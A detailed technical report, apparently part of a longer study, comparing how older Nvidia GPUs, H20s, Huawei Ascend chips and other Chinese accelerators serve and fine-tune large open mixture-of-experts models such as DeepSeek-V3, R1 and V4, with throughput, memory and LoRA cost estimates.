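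yobo2u also reports that a lone user waited an average of 0.3 seconds for the first token, which is suspiciously fast. The prompts averaged about 43,000 tokens. Even if Flash used only 8 billion parameters to read each one, as V4.1-Flash does, eight cards at their theoretical peak would need 0.27 seconds for the arithmetic, not counting attention. The server had probably cached some of the prompts already, so a user who opens a new document should expect a longer wait.

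The cloud company Lambda measured similar totals for V4-Flash on much newer servers, with 1,262 tokens a second on eight H100s and 1,222 on eight B200s. It ran 32 requests at a time with 8,192-token prompts. This doesn't mean an A800 is as fast as a B200, because the tests used different prompts, loads and software. The B200s were also no faster than the H100s, which suggests that the software wasn't making good use of the newer chip.

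### How software leaves old cards behind

A GPU carries out each step of a model with a small program called a kernel. To get the most speed, developers often write kernels that use instructions specific to one chip generation, and those kernels won't run on older cards. Kernels written in Triton, a more general language, run on several generations, though often more slowly.

V3 and R1 can run on an A100 because vLLM has a Triton kernel for their attention. V3.2 added sparse attention, and at its release Red Hat (2025) listed only Hopper and Blackwell, Nvidia's later data-centre generations, as ready to run it in vLLM. The vLLM team (2025) planned to support more hardware. A year later, vLLM's *Attention Backend Feature Support* lists sparse kernels for AMD and Intel chips, but the Nvidia kernels for V3.2's kind of attention still require Hopper or newer. vLLM stops with an error if it has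 no compatible kernel.

SGLang also chooses a kernel automatically, but it warns that some kernels don't work on every chip. It gives settings for running V3.2 on Hopper and Blackwell. Z.ai's GLM-5 has the same structure as V3.2, and SGLang's *GLM 5* recommends H100s, H200s, B200s or AMD cards for it and doesn't mention the A100.

It is less clear whether an A100 can run V4 and V4.1-Flash. vLLM lists a kernel for each with no minimum chip generation, but it compiles the list from its own compatibility checks, so the missing minimum may only mean that nobody wrote a check. MiniMax's M3, which uses another kind of sparse attention, has a similar entry. yobo2u's patch is better evidence that an A100 can run V4's attention, but it also suggests that someone has to adapt the code first.

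Software support for older cards sometimes improves over time. In *Can it run on A100/A800 with VLLM?*, a vLLM user, Parkerlambert123, was told that vLLM couldn't run FP8 mixture-of-experts models on A100s because its expert kernel didn't work with Marlin. Developers have since written Marlin kernels for experts.

The 8-bit integer format has a less certain future on Nvidia hardware, since Red Hat says vLLM doesn't support it on Blackwell. Other chips still depend on it. Like the A100, Huawei's Ascend 910C lacks FP8, and *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a similar conversion of R1 for that chip. Even for R1, vLLM's *DeepSeek R1* leaves out the A100 and recommends only newer Nvidia cards and AMD cards.

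### How far V100s go

The V100, the generation before the A100, has at most 32 GB of memory. Its matrix units can't use 8-bit integers or BF16, both of which the A100 supports. vLLM's *Supported Hardware*, which covers an older release, shows that V100s could use one common 4-bit format, GPTQ, but not Marlin. Eight V100s have 256 GB in total, too little for R1 even in 4 bits.

Hobbyists still use V100s for smaller models. In a forum thread on Moonshot AI's page for Kimi K3, one user claims more than 55 tokens a second from an 80-billion-parameter MoE model on V100s, using a patched version of vLLM. The thread also contains a plan to run K3 on two V100s and 1.5 TB of server memory. The poster hadn't built the machine, and K3's 72 GB of attention weights wouldn't fit in the two cards' combined 64 GB.

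### Electricity and service life

If Meituan's A100s ran at their 400-watt limit, they used about 2.5 joules per output token. The same calculation gives 1.5 for Ant's H20s and 0.65 for DeepSeek's H800s, counting the prefill machines in both cases. Some of that difference comes from software.

The cost of electricity alone is a poor reason to replace A100s a company already owns. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a card running at its power limit all year uses about $350 of electricity, excluding cooling and the rest of the server, while an H20 cost roughly $12,000 in April 2025. Limited power is a stronger reason, because at these token rates a data centre with a fixed supply would get about four times as many tokens from H800s. A Chinese company that can't get newer chips has good reason to keep its A100s running.

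yobo2u's test shows A800s running a current model about six years after the A100's launch. V100s date from 2017, and some have passed to individuals. Users in the Kimi K3 thread look for them on Xianyu, a large Chinese second-hand site, and one prices a pair of 32 GB cards with a linking board at $850 to $1,150. Others in the thread call the hardware prices in his plan impossibly low, so the figure is a weak guide to what a retired card costs.

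### From one server to thousands of cards

One user needs only a single server. Eight 80 GB cards can hold R1 in 4 bits, and they run V4-Flash at more than 200 tokens a second, well above the minimum of ten. Eight 40 GB cards have 320 GB in total, which is slightly too little for R1 but enough for V4-Flash's weights.

An organisation could use two servers set up like Meituan's, whose sixteen cards generated about 2,500 tokens a second, enough for 125 users at 20 each if the speed divided evenly. With long conversations, memory would run out before the operator reached 125 users. R1's 8-bit weights take 42 GB of each card, and when the cards split every layer, each one also keeps a full copy of the cache. The remaining 38 GB can hold at most 54 conversations of 10,000 tokens, unless the operator divides the cache among the cards. Kimi K3 would need at least three servers for its weights. Amazon's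 Ergo would need two, because its 626 GB would leave only 14 GB free on one.

Running a mass service on A100s with Meituan's software would be wasteful, because matching DeepSeek's early-2025 output would take about 12,400 of them, compared with about 1,800 H800s. Part of that gap comes from software, since DeepSeek's was much better suited to large batches. An A100 has as much memory as an H800, 61 percent of its bandwidth and 32 percent of its arithmetic speed, so equally good software should cut the number to between 3,000 and 5,700. The higher figure is more realistic for V3 and R1, because their attention needs so much arithmetic. At 400 watts each, 5,700 A100s would draw 2.3 megawatts, compared with about 1.3 for the H800s.

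## How well do Chinese-made accelerators serve large open models?

Huawei's Ascend accelerators can serve large open models at any scale, and DeepSeek already runs part of its public service on them. In Huawei's own test with DeepSeek-R1, an Ascend 910C processed and generated tokens about 90 percent as fast as an H100. But that speed depends on software that specialists tuned for one model. A researcher who ran a newer DeepSeek model on Ascend chips in 2026 needed twelve patches to get it working. There is much less evidence about other Chinese makers' accelerators.

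### Huawei's chips

The 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2024, combines two identical dies in one package. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, each die has 24 "cube" cores, which multiply matrices, and 48 "vector" cores for simpler steps such as scaling or adding numbers. The older 910B has one die and 64 GB of memory, half as much as the 910C. R1's 8-bit weights alone would fill more than ten 910Bs, so in practice they take two eight-card servers. AISBench's *Evaluating DeepSeek-R1’s Mathematical Capabilities Based on Ascend 800I-A2* describes reproducing R1's published maths scores on cards of this kind. *ENEC* (2026), based on work with a 910B2, describes Ascend chips as strong in arithmetic but short of memory and slow to exchange data with the CPU. The slow CPU link causes long delays when part of a model is kept in main memory and copied over as needed.

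Huawei's next generation comes in two main versions. The 950PR has slower memory and suits prefill, while the 950DT has much faster memory and suits decode.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | Operations per byte at balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 | about 1,500 (integer only) | 470 |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 | 1,000 | 625 |
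| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4.0 | 1,034 | 259 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 | 1,979 | 590 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 4.0 | 296 | 74 |

On paper, the 950DT matches the H20's memory bandwidth and has three and a half times its arithmetic speed. The 910C, like the A100, lacks FP8 support, so operators convert DeepSeek's weights to integers before serving the model. The 910C's arithmetic speed is calculated from the efficiency figures in Huawei's paper. The 950DT's speed and bandwidth come from TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, and its memory size comes from Huawei's 2025 announcement.

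Individual cards can differ from these figures. Shan and Patel (2026) explain in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that only a fraction of Huawei's dies and memory stacks meet the intended specification, so Huawei sells the weaker ones as lower grades and pairs weak memory with weak compute. The 950PR they tested had 28 cube cores and drew 203 watts with no program running.

### The software that replaces CUDA

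Almost all AI software was written for CUDA, the layer of drivers, libraries and tools between a program and an Nvidia chip. Huawei's equivalent is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). It includes the driver, a runtime that schedules work on the chip, a library of ready-made kernels, and a library that moves data between chips. An adapter connects CANN to PyTorch, the framework most developers use, and the vLLM-Ascend plug-in connects it to the vLLM serving engine.

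*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) contradicts the claim in Huawei's paper that porting existing programs to CANN is "almost friction-free". vLLM-Ascend rewrites large parts of vLLM and supports only some of its features. It also lacks a compiler that builds new kernels while a model is running, which vLLM has on Nvidia chips. If Huawei's library doesn't cover a step, the software runs it a slower way or crashes.

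### How CloudMatrix384 joins 384 chips

A 910C does 8-bit arithmetic at about three quarters of an H100's speed and is further behind Nvidia's newer chips. Huawei compensates by connecting many more chips. Its CloudMatrix384 links 384 of the 910Cs and 192 of Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs through a network called the Unified Bus. The 48 servers, each with eight 910Cs, fill twelve racks, and the switches that connect them fill four more.

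Each server has seven switch chips. Each of the seven connects to sixteen larger switch chips in the communication racks, and each larger chip has 48 ports, one per server. The network therefore has enough capacity for all the servers to send at full speed at once. According to Huawei, an accelerator exchanges data with one in another server at no less than 97 percent of the speed it gets within its own server, with less than a microsecond of extra delay.

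Mixture-of-experts models benefit most from CloudMatrix384's faster communication between chips. Huawei compared the system with H800s running DeepSeek's communication software, with the experts spread over 256 dies or GPUs. Sending tokens to the experts took 152 microseconds on CloudMatrix384 and 194 on the H800s, while collecting the results took 149 and 360. Because CloudMatrix384's chips spent less time waiting, overlapping communication with calculation raised decode throughput by less than 10 percent. SGLang's developers reported a 35 percent throughput gain from the same technique on H100s.

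The CloudMatrix384's drawback is its power use. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a full system draws about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The CloudMatrix384 can do about 1.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic, so each operation takes roughly 2.3 times as much energy.

### Huawei's test of DeepSeek-R1

Engineers from Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that hosts AI models, served R1 on 256 of the 384 chips. They assigned 96 chips to prefill, in six groups of sixteen, and the other 160 to decode. The decode chips have 320 dies, each of which held one expert. Those experts were R1's 256 routed experts, extra copies of the busiest ones, and copies of the shared expert.

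The paper sets its results beside published figures for Nvidia chips, all for prompts or contexts of roughly 4,000 to 5,000 tokens where the length is known:

| System | Prefill (tokens/s per chip) | Decode (tokens/s per chip) | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, CloudMatrix384 | 5,655 | 1,943 | 49 ms |
| H100, SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 | 56 ms |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 | about 50 ms |
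| H800, DeepSeek's profiling run | 7,839 | 2,325 | 50 ms |

The paper's abstract gives a higher prefill speed of 6,688 tokens a second, a projection that assumes every expert receives an equal share of the work. On the same assumption, the H100 would reach 7,417. The 910C achieves about 90 percent of the H100's prefill speed in both the measured and projected cases. DeepSeek's live figures are a weaker comparison because they come from real traffic.

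The decode speed also depends on the engineers' assumption that 70 percent of the model's guesses, made one token ahead, would be right. That is cautious, since DeepSeek's published figures for V3 are all 80 percent or higher.

Each chip reached 1,943 tokens a second while generating 96 answers at once, or about 20 tokens a second per answer. With 24 answers at once, a chip generated 974 tokens a second, or about 41 per answer. With eight, it generated 538, or 67 per answer.

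R1 lost little accuracy when converted to 8-bit integers. The engineers compared the converted model with DeepSeek's own online version on 16 benchmarks. The converted model scored 71.7 on GPQA-Diamond against the online version's 71.8, 79.0 on AIME 2024 against 78.1, and 63.8 on the LiveCodeBench programming test against 63.4. The largest loss was 0.7 points, on a Chinese question-answering test.

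The network also makes it quicker to reuse earlier work, which matters for coding agents in particular. The servers pool their ordinary memory and keep the KV cache of past conversations there, where any chip can fetch it. Users waited about two and a half seconds for the first token with no reuse, and 59 percent less when 90 percent of each prompt was already in the pool.

The abstract makes the bolder claim that the 910C is more efficient than the H100 and H800. It measures efficiency as tokens per second divided by the chip's peak arithmetic speed, which comes to 1.29 for the 910C in decode and 1.10 for the H100. This ratio favors chips with little arithmetic capacity. By the same calculation, Ant Group's H20s would score about 2.3 in decode and 7.0 in prefill, far above any chip in Huawei's paper, even though an operator needs more than twice as many H20s as H800s. The ratio indicates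 how well the software uses a chip. To work out the cost per token, a buyer would instead need the prices of the chips, switches and electricity.

By a rough comparison, the 910C uses modestly more electricity per token than the H100 when it runs software as good as Huawei's. SemiAnalysis' estimate works out to about 1.46 kilowatts per 910C, including its share of the CPUs and switches. Nvidia rates its eight-GPU H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 per GPU, excluding the network between servers. At the decode speeds in the table, the 910C uses about 0.75 joules per token and the H100 about 0.59.

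### Does a 910C reach 60 percent of an H100?

In February 2025, social-media posts and then press reports said DeepSeek's own tests had found that a 910C delivers 60 percent of an H100's inference performance, a lower estimate than Huawei's. The claim has circulated without the model, batch size, context length or number format used in the tests. A ratio between two chips means little without these details, as the H20's supposed 20 percent lead over the H100 illustrates.

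The second-hand estimate that the 910C reaches 60 percent of the H100's performance is plausible for its time, but it is better understood as describing early software than the chip itself. The 910C has about 76 percent of the H100's 8-bit arithmetic speed and 96 percent of its bandwidth, so 60 percent would mean that its software used the chip somewhat less efficiently than the H100's software did. Four months later, Huawei reported about 90 percent in a paper, after its engineers had written new kernels for R1. Their attention kernel used 65 percent of the chip's peak arithmetic in the most demanding case, about the same as DeepSeek's kernel on an H800. An operator without such kernels could end up well below 60 percent.

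### What happened when an outsider tried it

Yu, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, published the most detailed independent account in July 2026. Yu ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a single system of sixteen Ascend 910 devices with 64 GB each. (A 910C appears to software as two such devices.) According to NVIDIA, the model has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active.

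The first version, in 8-bit integers, took up about 300 GB. Yu used it to grade the answers of twenty other language models on questions about values and safety, with tens of thousands of prompts for each. The second, in 16-bit precision with an added vision component, took up about 540 GB. Yu tested it on questions about images.

Both models eventually gave correct results. The vision model scored 57.8 percent on the MMMU benchmark, in line with a reference version running on the model's original software. Getting that far was difficult:

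- vLLM-Ascend could split each layer across at most eight devices. To use all sixteen for one copy of the vision model, Yu had to put half the layers on each set of eight, an arrangement the plug-in's developers had hardly tested.
- At the boundary between the two sets, the software merged several streams of intermediate values that should have stayed separate. The model kept running but gave wrong answers.
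- The software never reserved the memory that sparse attention needed in the vision model. The server started normally and crashed on the first real prompt.
- Under sustained load, devices stopped with errors about invalid memory addresses, and the server had to restart.
- Guessing tokens ahead made the server less stable, so the safest set-up did without it.

Speed was also disappointing, with the grading model performing best at about four streams of requests. With six, dozens of requests were waiting, total throughput fell, and each stream ran at about a fifth of its former speed. A stream evidently carried many requests at once, so four streams should not be read as a limit of four users on the sixteen devices. Yu calls the measurements coarse and presents them only as evidence that throughput peaks early.

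Most of the workarounds gave up speed for reliability. Yu applied the patches automatically at every start, switched off several features meant to raise throughput, and wrote a monitor that checked the server every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure. Yu also recommends comparing intermediate results with a trusted version of the model, since this was the only way to catch errors that didn't cause a crash.

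Nearly all of these faults come from software. Yu traces the crashes and wrong answers to untested combinations of features, and the low throughput to Huawei's kernels and the scheduler. Yu suspects the kernel library caused the address errors, which look like hardware faults, because they came and went with the load and the shape of the data. The main hardware problem is the chip's small memory. The vision model took up 36 of the 59 GB that Yu made available on each device, which left little room for the cache.

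New models also cause trouble on other chips. Shan and colleagues report that when V4 Pro came out in April 2026, AMD's MI355X could generate only one or two tokens a second per user. AMD's engineers achieved their hundredfold improvement within a month, almost entirely by replacing generic code with kernels written for the chip. Even Nvidia's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, silently produced wrong answers with V4 Pro for more than a week. Yu tested only one version of vLLM-Ascend, with a model only months old, so later releases may well have fixed some of the problems.

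SGLang's documentation suggests that a better-tuned set-up can do much more. It gives settings for running the 8-bit V4-Flash on eight 910C-class cards, with a target of 50 milliseconds per output token for 160 simultaneous requests with 8,000-token prompts. Meeting that target would give each user 20 tokens a second, for a total of up to 3,200. These speeds are targets, not published measurements. The sixteen-card settings are for 800 requests. The eight-card settings also include about thirty environment variables, so even the official set-up supports Yu's complaint that a working installation depends on many fragile details.

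### DeepSeek's own service on Ascend

DeepSeek has gone further than anyone else in adapting open models to Huawei's chips. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* reported V4's launch in April 2026, and Huawei's documentation described how to run the model from the first day. Shan and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Huawei's Ascend chips in mind. At the end of September, DeepSeek published Ascend versions of the main kernel libraries behind its models, including TileLang, a language that lets developers write a kernel once for chips from several makers.

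On 1 December, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on the Ascend 950. IT之家's *国产算力换挡提速* reports figures from live traffic on 950DTs. With prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer arrived at 138 tokens a second. The wait was probably short because most of each prompt was already cached. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*, adds that the figures cover two hours of traffic and that DeepSeek recorded 205 milliseconds on an unnamed rival system.

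Users therefore notice little difference between the chips, but operators get much less throughput from each 950DT. According to TecnoAndroid, a 950DT generates about 6,800 tokens a second in decode when each user receives 212 tokens a second, roughly 30 percent of what one GPU in Nvidia's GB200 manages at the same speed per user. In prefill it processes 26,030 tokens a second, compared with 77,740 for the Nvidia GPU. Decode ran at 2,469 tokens a second before DeepSeek improved its kernels and spread the experts over 64 cards instead of 32, changes that together made it 2.75 times as fast.

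Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* reports that a single DeepSeek cluster handles 155 trillion tokens a day, about 200 times as many as the whole service handled in early 2025. These are DeepSeek's own numbers, but they describe a working service with paying customers, so they are stronger evidence than a vendor's benchmark. It is unclear how much of DeepSeek's traffic runs on Ascend chips.

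Other operators can't simply copy the system. Its code, DeepInfer, runs only V4.1-Flash. ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* reports that it supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the Ascend 950 but no older Nvidia generation. Owners of 910Bs and 910Cs still depend on SGLang or vLLM-Ascend. DeepSeek has not released the parts that manage the cache and balance the load, and it says the smallest efficient installation has 128 accelerators.

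This helps explain why Shan and Patel called Huawei's software "already mature and well developed" three months after Yu described the opposite. They studied kernels that DeepSeek's engineers had written for DeepSeek's models on the newest chips. Yu used a general-purpose plug-in on the previous generation of chips, with a vision model that the plug-in's developers hadn't planned for. Both accounts can be right, and most organisations are closer to Yu's situation than to DeepSeek's.

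### Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX and Kunlun

Most claims about other Chinese accelerators come from the companies that make or work with them. In December 2025, the Chinese GPU maker Moore Threads and SiliconFlow announced that one MTT S5000 card running the full DeepSeek-V3 could process more than 4,000 prompt tokens a second or generate more than 1,000. That generation speed is about half what Huawei reports for a 910C, but the comparison is rough because the speeds per user may differ.

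Cambricon published code for running DeepSeek-V3.2 the same day the model was released in September 2025. When Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, it listed chips from Huawei and all five other makers as able to run the model. Kunlun chips come from a subsidiary of the search company Baidu. This kind of support shows that a model runs, but not how fast, how reliably or for how many users.

Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* cites unnamed industry insiders who say that more Chinese chipmakers now match the chips Nvidia supplies to China. This is weak evidence, and matching those chips would be a modest achievement if the insiders mean the H20. The claims for these five makers have no support comparable to Huawei's paper or Yu's study, so ranking their chips against the 910C would be guesswork.

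### Which users can rely on them

One person could get excellent speed from a 910C server, since Huawei measured 67 tokens a second per user with eight users on each chip. Few individuals would buy one, and smaller Ascend cards are a poor substitute. Kunpeng, Huawei's site for its CPU developers, reports "suboptimal performance" when a 70-billion-parameter model runs unmodified on two Atlas 300I Duo cards. In a project called *ds4 ascend*, a hobbyist is trying to run V4-Flash on two Atlas cards with 2-bit experts, but is still working on getting correct answers before improving speed. A gaming card in a large server is the easier choice for a single user.

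An organisation can get by with one or two 910C servers. Eight chips have 1,024 GB of memory, enough to hold V3 or R1 in 8 bits with about 350 GB to spare, or V4-Flash with far more to spare. For very long prompts, SGLang recommends 32 cards for DeepSeek-V3.2, with a target of 26 milliseconds per token at 128,000 tokens of input. Kimi K3 would need at least two servers in 4 bits and three in 8 bits, if the software supported it. The main requirement is staff who can keep the system running. An organisation that runs a well-supported DeepSeek model in a recommended configuration may have few problems. One that wants an unusual model, or a new one in its first weeks, should expect an experience like Yu's.

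Chinese-made accelerators can serve large open models at mass scale, judging by the demands of DeepSeek's live service. At the speeds in Huawei's paper, about 1,550 910Cs, or four CloudMatrix384 systems, could have handled DeepSeek's traffic of early 2025, compared with an average of 1,800 H800s. Real traffic would probably require somewhat more 910Cs. The 950DT is a better chip for the newest models, and DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia. For an operator of that size, writing kernels costs little compared with the hardware, so how many chips Huawei can make matters more than how well each one serves a model.

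## Can these chips fine-tune large open models?

H20s, A100s and Huawei's Ascend chips can all fine-tune a model of DeepSeek-V3's size. A couple of gaming cards in a large server can too, but very slowly. Training all the model's parameters takes a hundred or more data-centre chips. Most users can avoid this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added parameters and works about as well for many purposes. Sixteen H20s could finish a sizeable LoRA run on V3 overnight.

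Fine-tuning can teach a model a writing style, a specialist subject or a new task, but it can also weaken the model's safeguards against misuse.

### Memory for training

In full fine-tuning, the model first makes predictions about a batch of text (the forward pass). The software then works back through the layers to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and an optimiser adjusts the parameters. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter. A common set-up therefore stores four things per parameter:

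- the weight in 16 bits (2 bytes)
- its gradient, the direction in which it should change (2 bytes)
- a 32-bit copy of the weight, so that tiny changes aren't lost to rounding (4 bytes)
- Adam's two averages (8 bytes)

At 16 bytes per parameter, V3 needs 10.7 TB of memory, sixteen times the size of its 8-bit weights when served. That would fill 112 H20s, 135 A100s or 448 RTX 4090s. Tencent Cloud recommends 256 GPUs for full fine-tuning of V3 or R1, even with texts of at most 2,048 tokens.

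LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

The rank, r, sets how narrow B and A are, and α is a constant that scales the change. One of V3's expert matrices measures 7,168 by 2,048 and has 14.7 million parameters. At rank 8, its B and A together have 8 × (7,168 + 2,048) = 73,728 parameters, or half a percent as many. Rank-8 adapters on all of V3's routed experts have 3.3 billion parameters in total. Only these parameters need gradients and Adam's averages, so they take about 53 GB of memory.

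The frozen weights can stay in 8 or 4 bits because the software only has to read them and can expand them to 16 bits for the calculation. The 4-bit version of this method is called QLoRA.

| Method for V3 | Memory before activations | H20s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with Adam | 10.7 TB | 112 |
| LoRA on 16-bit weights | 1.39 TB | 15 |
| LoRA on 8-bit weights | 0.72 TB | 8 |
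| LoRA on 4-bit weights | 0.39 TB | 5 |

Training also has to keep activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, until the backward pass uses them. Software can save memory by keeping only the values that enter each layer and recalculating the rest. For V3, the saved values take about 0.9 MB per token, or 3.6 GB for a text of 4,096 tokens, plus working space for the layer in progress. Keeping all the activations would take more than ten times as much memory. Recalculation slows training because it amounts to a second forward pass.

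### What LoRA gives up

LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning when the dataset is too large for the adapter. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports tests of adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. High-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and ended with the same error. Learning slowed once a dataset held more than the adapter could store, which happened sooner at low ranks. LoRA also handled very large batches worse than full fine-tuning did, regardless of rank.

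In some tests, LoRA performs slightly worse than full fine-tuning even on modest datasets. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples, averaged over 10 to 20 runs. It also cites earlier work on Llama-2-7B in which adapters of rank 256 matched full fine-tuning in instruction tuning but not in continued pretraining, which involves training on large amounts of new text.

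On the other hand, LoRA damages a model's existing skills less than full fine-tuning does. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training BERT-base, a small, old language model, on several tasks in turn. Performance on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percent with full fine-tuning and 0.6 percent with LoRA. But LoRA also learned less, and its final average accuracy was 59.5 percent, compared with 64.5 percent for full fine-tuning.

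Even when LoRA and full fine-tuning get equal test scores, they leave very different structures in the weight matrices, as Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. Some of LoRA's shortfall may be fixable, since adapters often leave part of their capacity unused. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) added a term to the training objective that spread the changes more widely across each adapter, and the models then kept more of their ability to predict Wikipedia text.

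LoRA is also easier to get wrong. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that it is more sensitive than full fine-tuning to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so someone who uses the full fine-tuning rate may wrongly conclude that LoRA doesn't work. Most of this evidence comes from models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, and it is unclear how far it applies to V3 or Kimi K3.

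### A worked example

A forward pass takes about two operations per active parameter per token. The backward pass takes two more to carry the error back through the layers, and full fine-tuning takes another two to calculate a gradient for each weight. LoRA skips those last two for the frozen weights, so it needs about four operations instead of six. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing Thinking Machines' results, gives the same ratio, about 67 percent.

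Suppose a company wants to fine-tune V3 on 100 million tokens, the equivalent of several hundred books, using sixteen H20s that run at 30 percent of their peak 16-bit speed:

4 × 37 billion × 100 million = 1.48 × 10¹⁹ operations

16 × 148 trillion × 0.3 = 710 trillion operations a second

1.48 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 710 trillion = 20,800 seconds, or about 6 hours

The memory is sufficient if the frozen weights stay in 8 bits, which leaves about 50 GB on each card for activations. Keeping them in 16 bits would leave less than 9 GB. The estimate excludes attention, which adds roughly an eighth for texts of 4,096 tokens, and recalculating activations, which adds half. With both, the run takes nearly ten hours. Huawei achieved the 30 percent when it trained a similar model on thousands of Ascend chips. A team with less carefully tuned software could easily need twice as long.

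On the same assumptions, the other data-centre chips are all faster than the H20:

| Sixteen chips of this kind | Peak 16-bit speed per chip (trillion operations/s) | Time for 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 5.8 hours |
| A100 | 312 | 2.7 hours |
| Ascend 910C | about 780 | 1.1 hours |
| H100 | 989.5 | 0.9 hours |

So the A100 should train about twice as fast as the H20. The A100's lack of FP8 hardly matters, because most fine-tuning uses 16-bit arithmetic. The H20's fast memory doesn't help much, because arithmetic speed limits training, as it does prefill.

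### Gaming cards: V3 at 40 tokens a second

KTransformers, which runs V3 on a gaming card by leaving the experts in main memory, can also fine-tune it. Its developers connected it to LLaMA-Factory, an open-source fine-tuning program. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* reports tests on a server with an Intel Xeon processor and two RTX 4090s, each with 48 GB of memory, twice the standard amount. The cards and the CPU divide the model as they do in serving, but the cards also train the adapters, and the CPU also runs the backward pass through the frozen experts.

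Fine-tuning V3 took about 70 GB of video memory and 1.2 to 1.3 TB of main memory. KVCache-AI says that two to four ordinary 24 GB cards are enough, but two have only 48 GB, and reaching 70 GB takes at least three. Fine-tuning needs so much main memory because the experts stay in 16 bits. At February 2026 spot prices, the main memory alone would cost about $41,000 to $51,000.

The server processed 40 tokens a second, so the 100 million tokens in the worked example would take 29 days. A day's training covers about 3.5 million tokens, enough for 10,000 short question-and-answer pairs. Better software might speed this up, because each training step took 203 seconds, and the experts' arithmetic would take only about 50 of those seconds at the CPU speed KVCache-AI measured.

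V3 did learn from this training. It picked up a playful "cat girl" way of talking from about 10,000 dialogues, and it came much closer to imitating the stilted Chinese of translated Western films. On multiple-choice questions from AfriMed-QA, a set of African medical exam questions, its accuracy rose from 58 to 79 percent, while that of the small DeepSeek-V2-Lite rose from 6 to 48 percent. Six percent is worse than guessing, so much of the smaller model's gain, and perhaps some of V3's, probably came from learning to answer in the expected format. KVCache-AI presents the results only as evidence that the system works, since most tests used a single dataset of at most 20,000 examples.

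The documentation describes adding LoRA adapters to the attention layers, but Thinking Machines found that adapters on attention alone do markedly worse than adapters on the experts, even with the same number of trained parameters. A gaming-card owner may therefore get less from LoRA than someone who can also train adapters on the experts.

KVCache-AI's *DPO Training with LLaMA-Factory* extends the method to preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It names Kimi K2 as a model users can substitute but reports no test of it. At 16 bits each, K2's trillion parameters would need about 2 TB of main memory.

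Full fine-tuning of V3 on gaming cards is unrealistic, although the cards calculate fast enough. With the high-precision sums common in training, an RTX 4090D performs about 147 trillion operations a second, almost exactly the same as an H20. But the job would take hundreds of cards, and data moves between them poorly. Nvidia reserves direct transfers between cards in different servers for its data-centre products. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that Tiny Corp. released modified drivers in 2024 that let 4090s exchange data directly, which helps within a server but doesn't make PCIe faster.

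Small models are much easier to fine-tune. V2-Lite, with 14 billion parameters by KVCache-AI's count, needed about 6 GB of video memory and 30 GB of main memory. KVCache-AI reports speeds of 530 tokens a second in one test and 228 in another.

### H20s and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

The best-known claim about training on H20s concerns Hunyuan-Large, an open MoE model that Tencent released in November 2024. It has 389 billion parameters, of which 52 billion are active, according to Tencent's *Hunyuan Large*. Gupta and colleagues report that Tencent states in the notes published with the code that it trained the model on H20s. They also examined the training script, which uses Nvidia's communication software, fast network links and eight GPUs per server. This setup is consistent with H20s but fits other data-centre cards equally well, so the identification depends on Tencent's statement.

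The script divides the weights, gradients and Adam's averages among all the cards, so none holds a full copy. Each card must fetch the missing pieces from the others as it goes through the layers. The H20 is better suited to this than its arithmetic speed suggests, because it has more memory than an H100 and Nvidia left its links to other cards at full speed.

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, which matters most in training. Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software can overcome export limits on hardware, but they put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance. Tencent's case shows that H20s can train a large model, but not that they do it cheaply, since a company would need nearly 6,700 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of 1,000 H100s.

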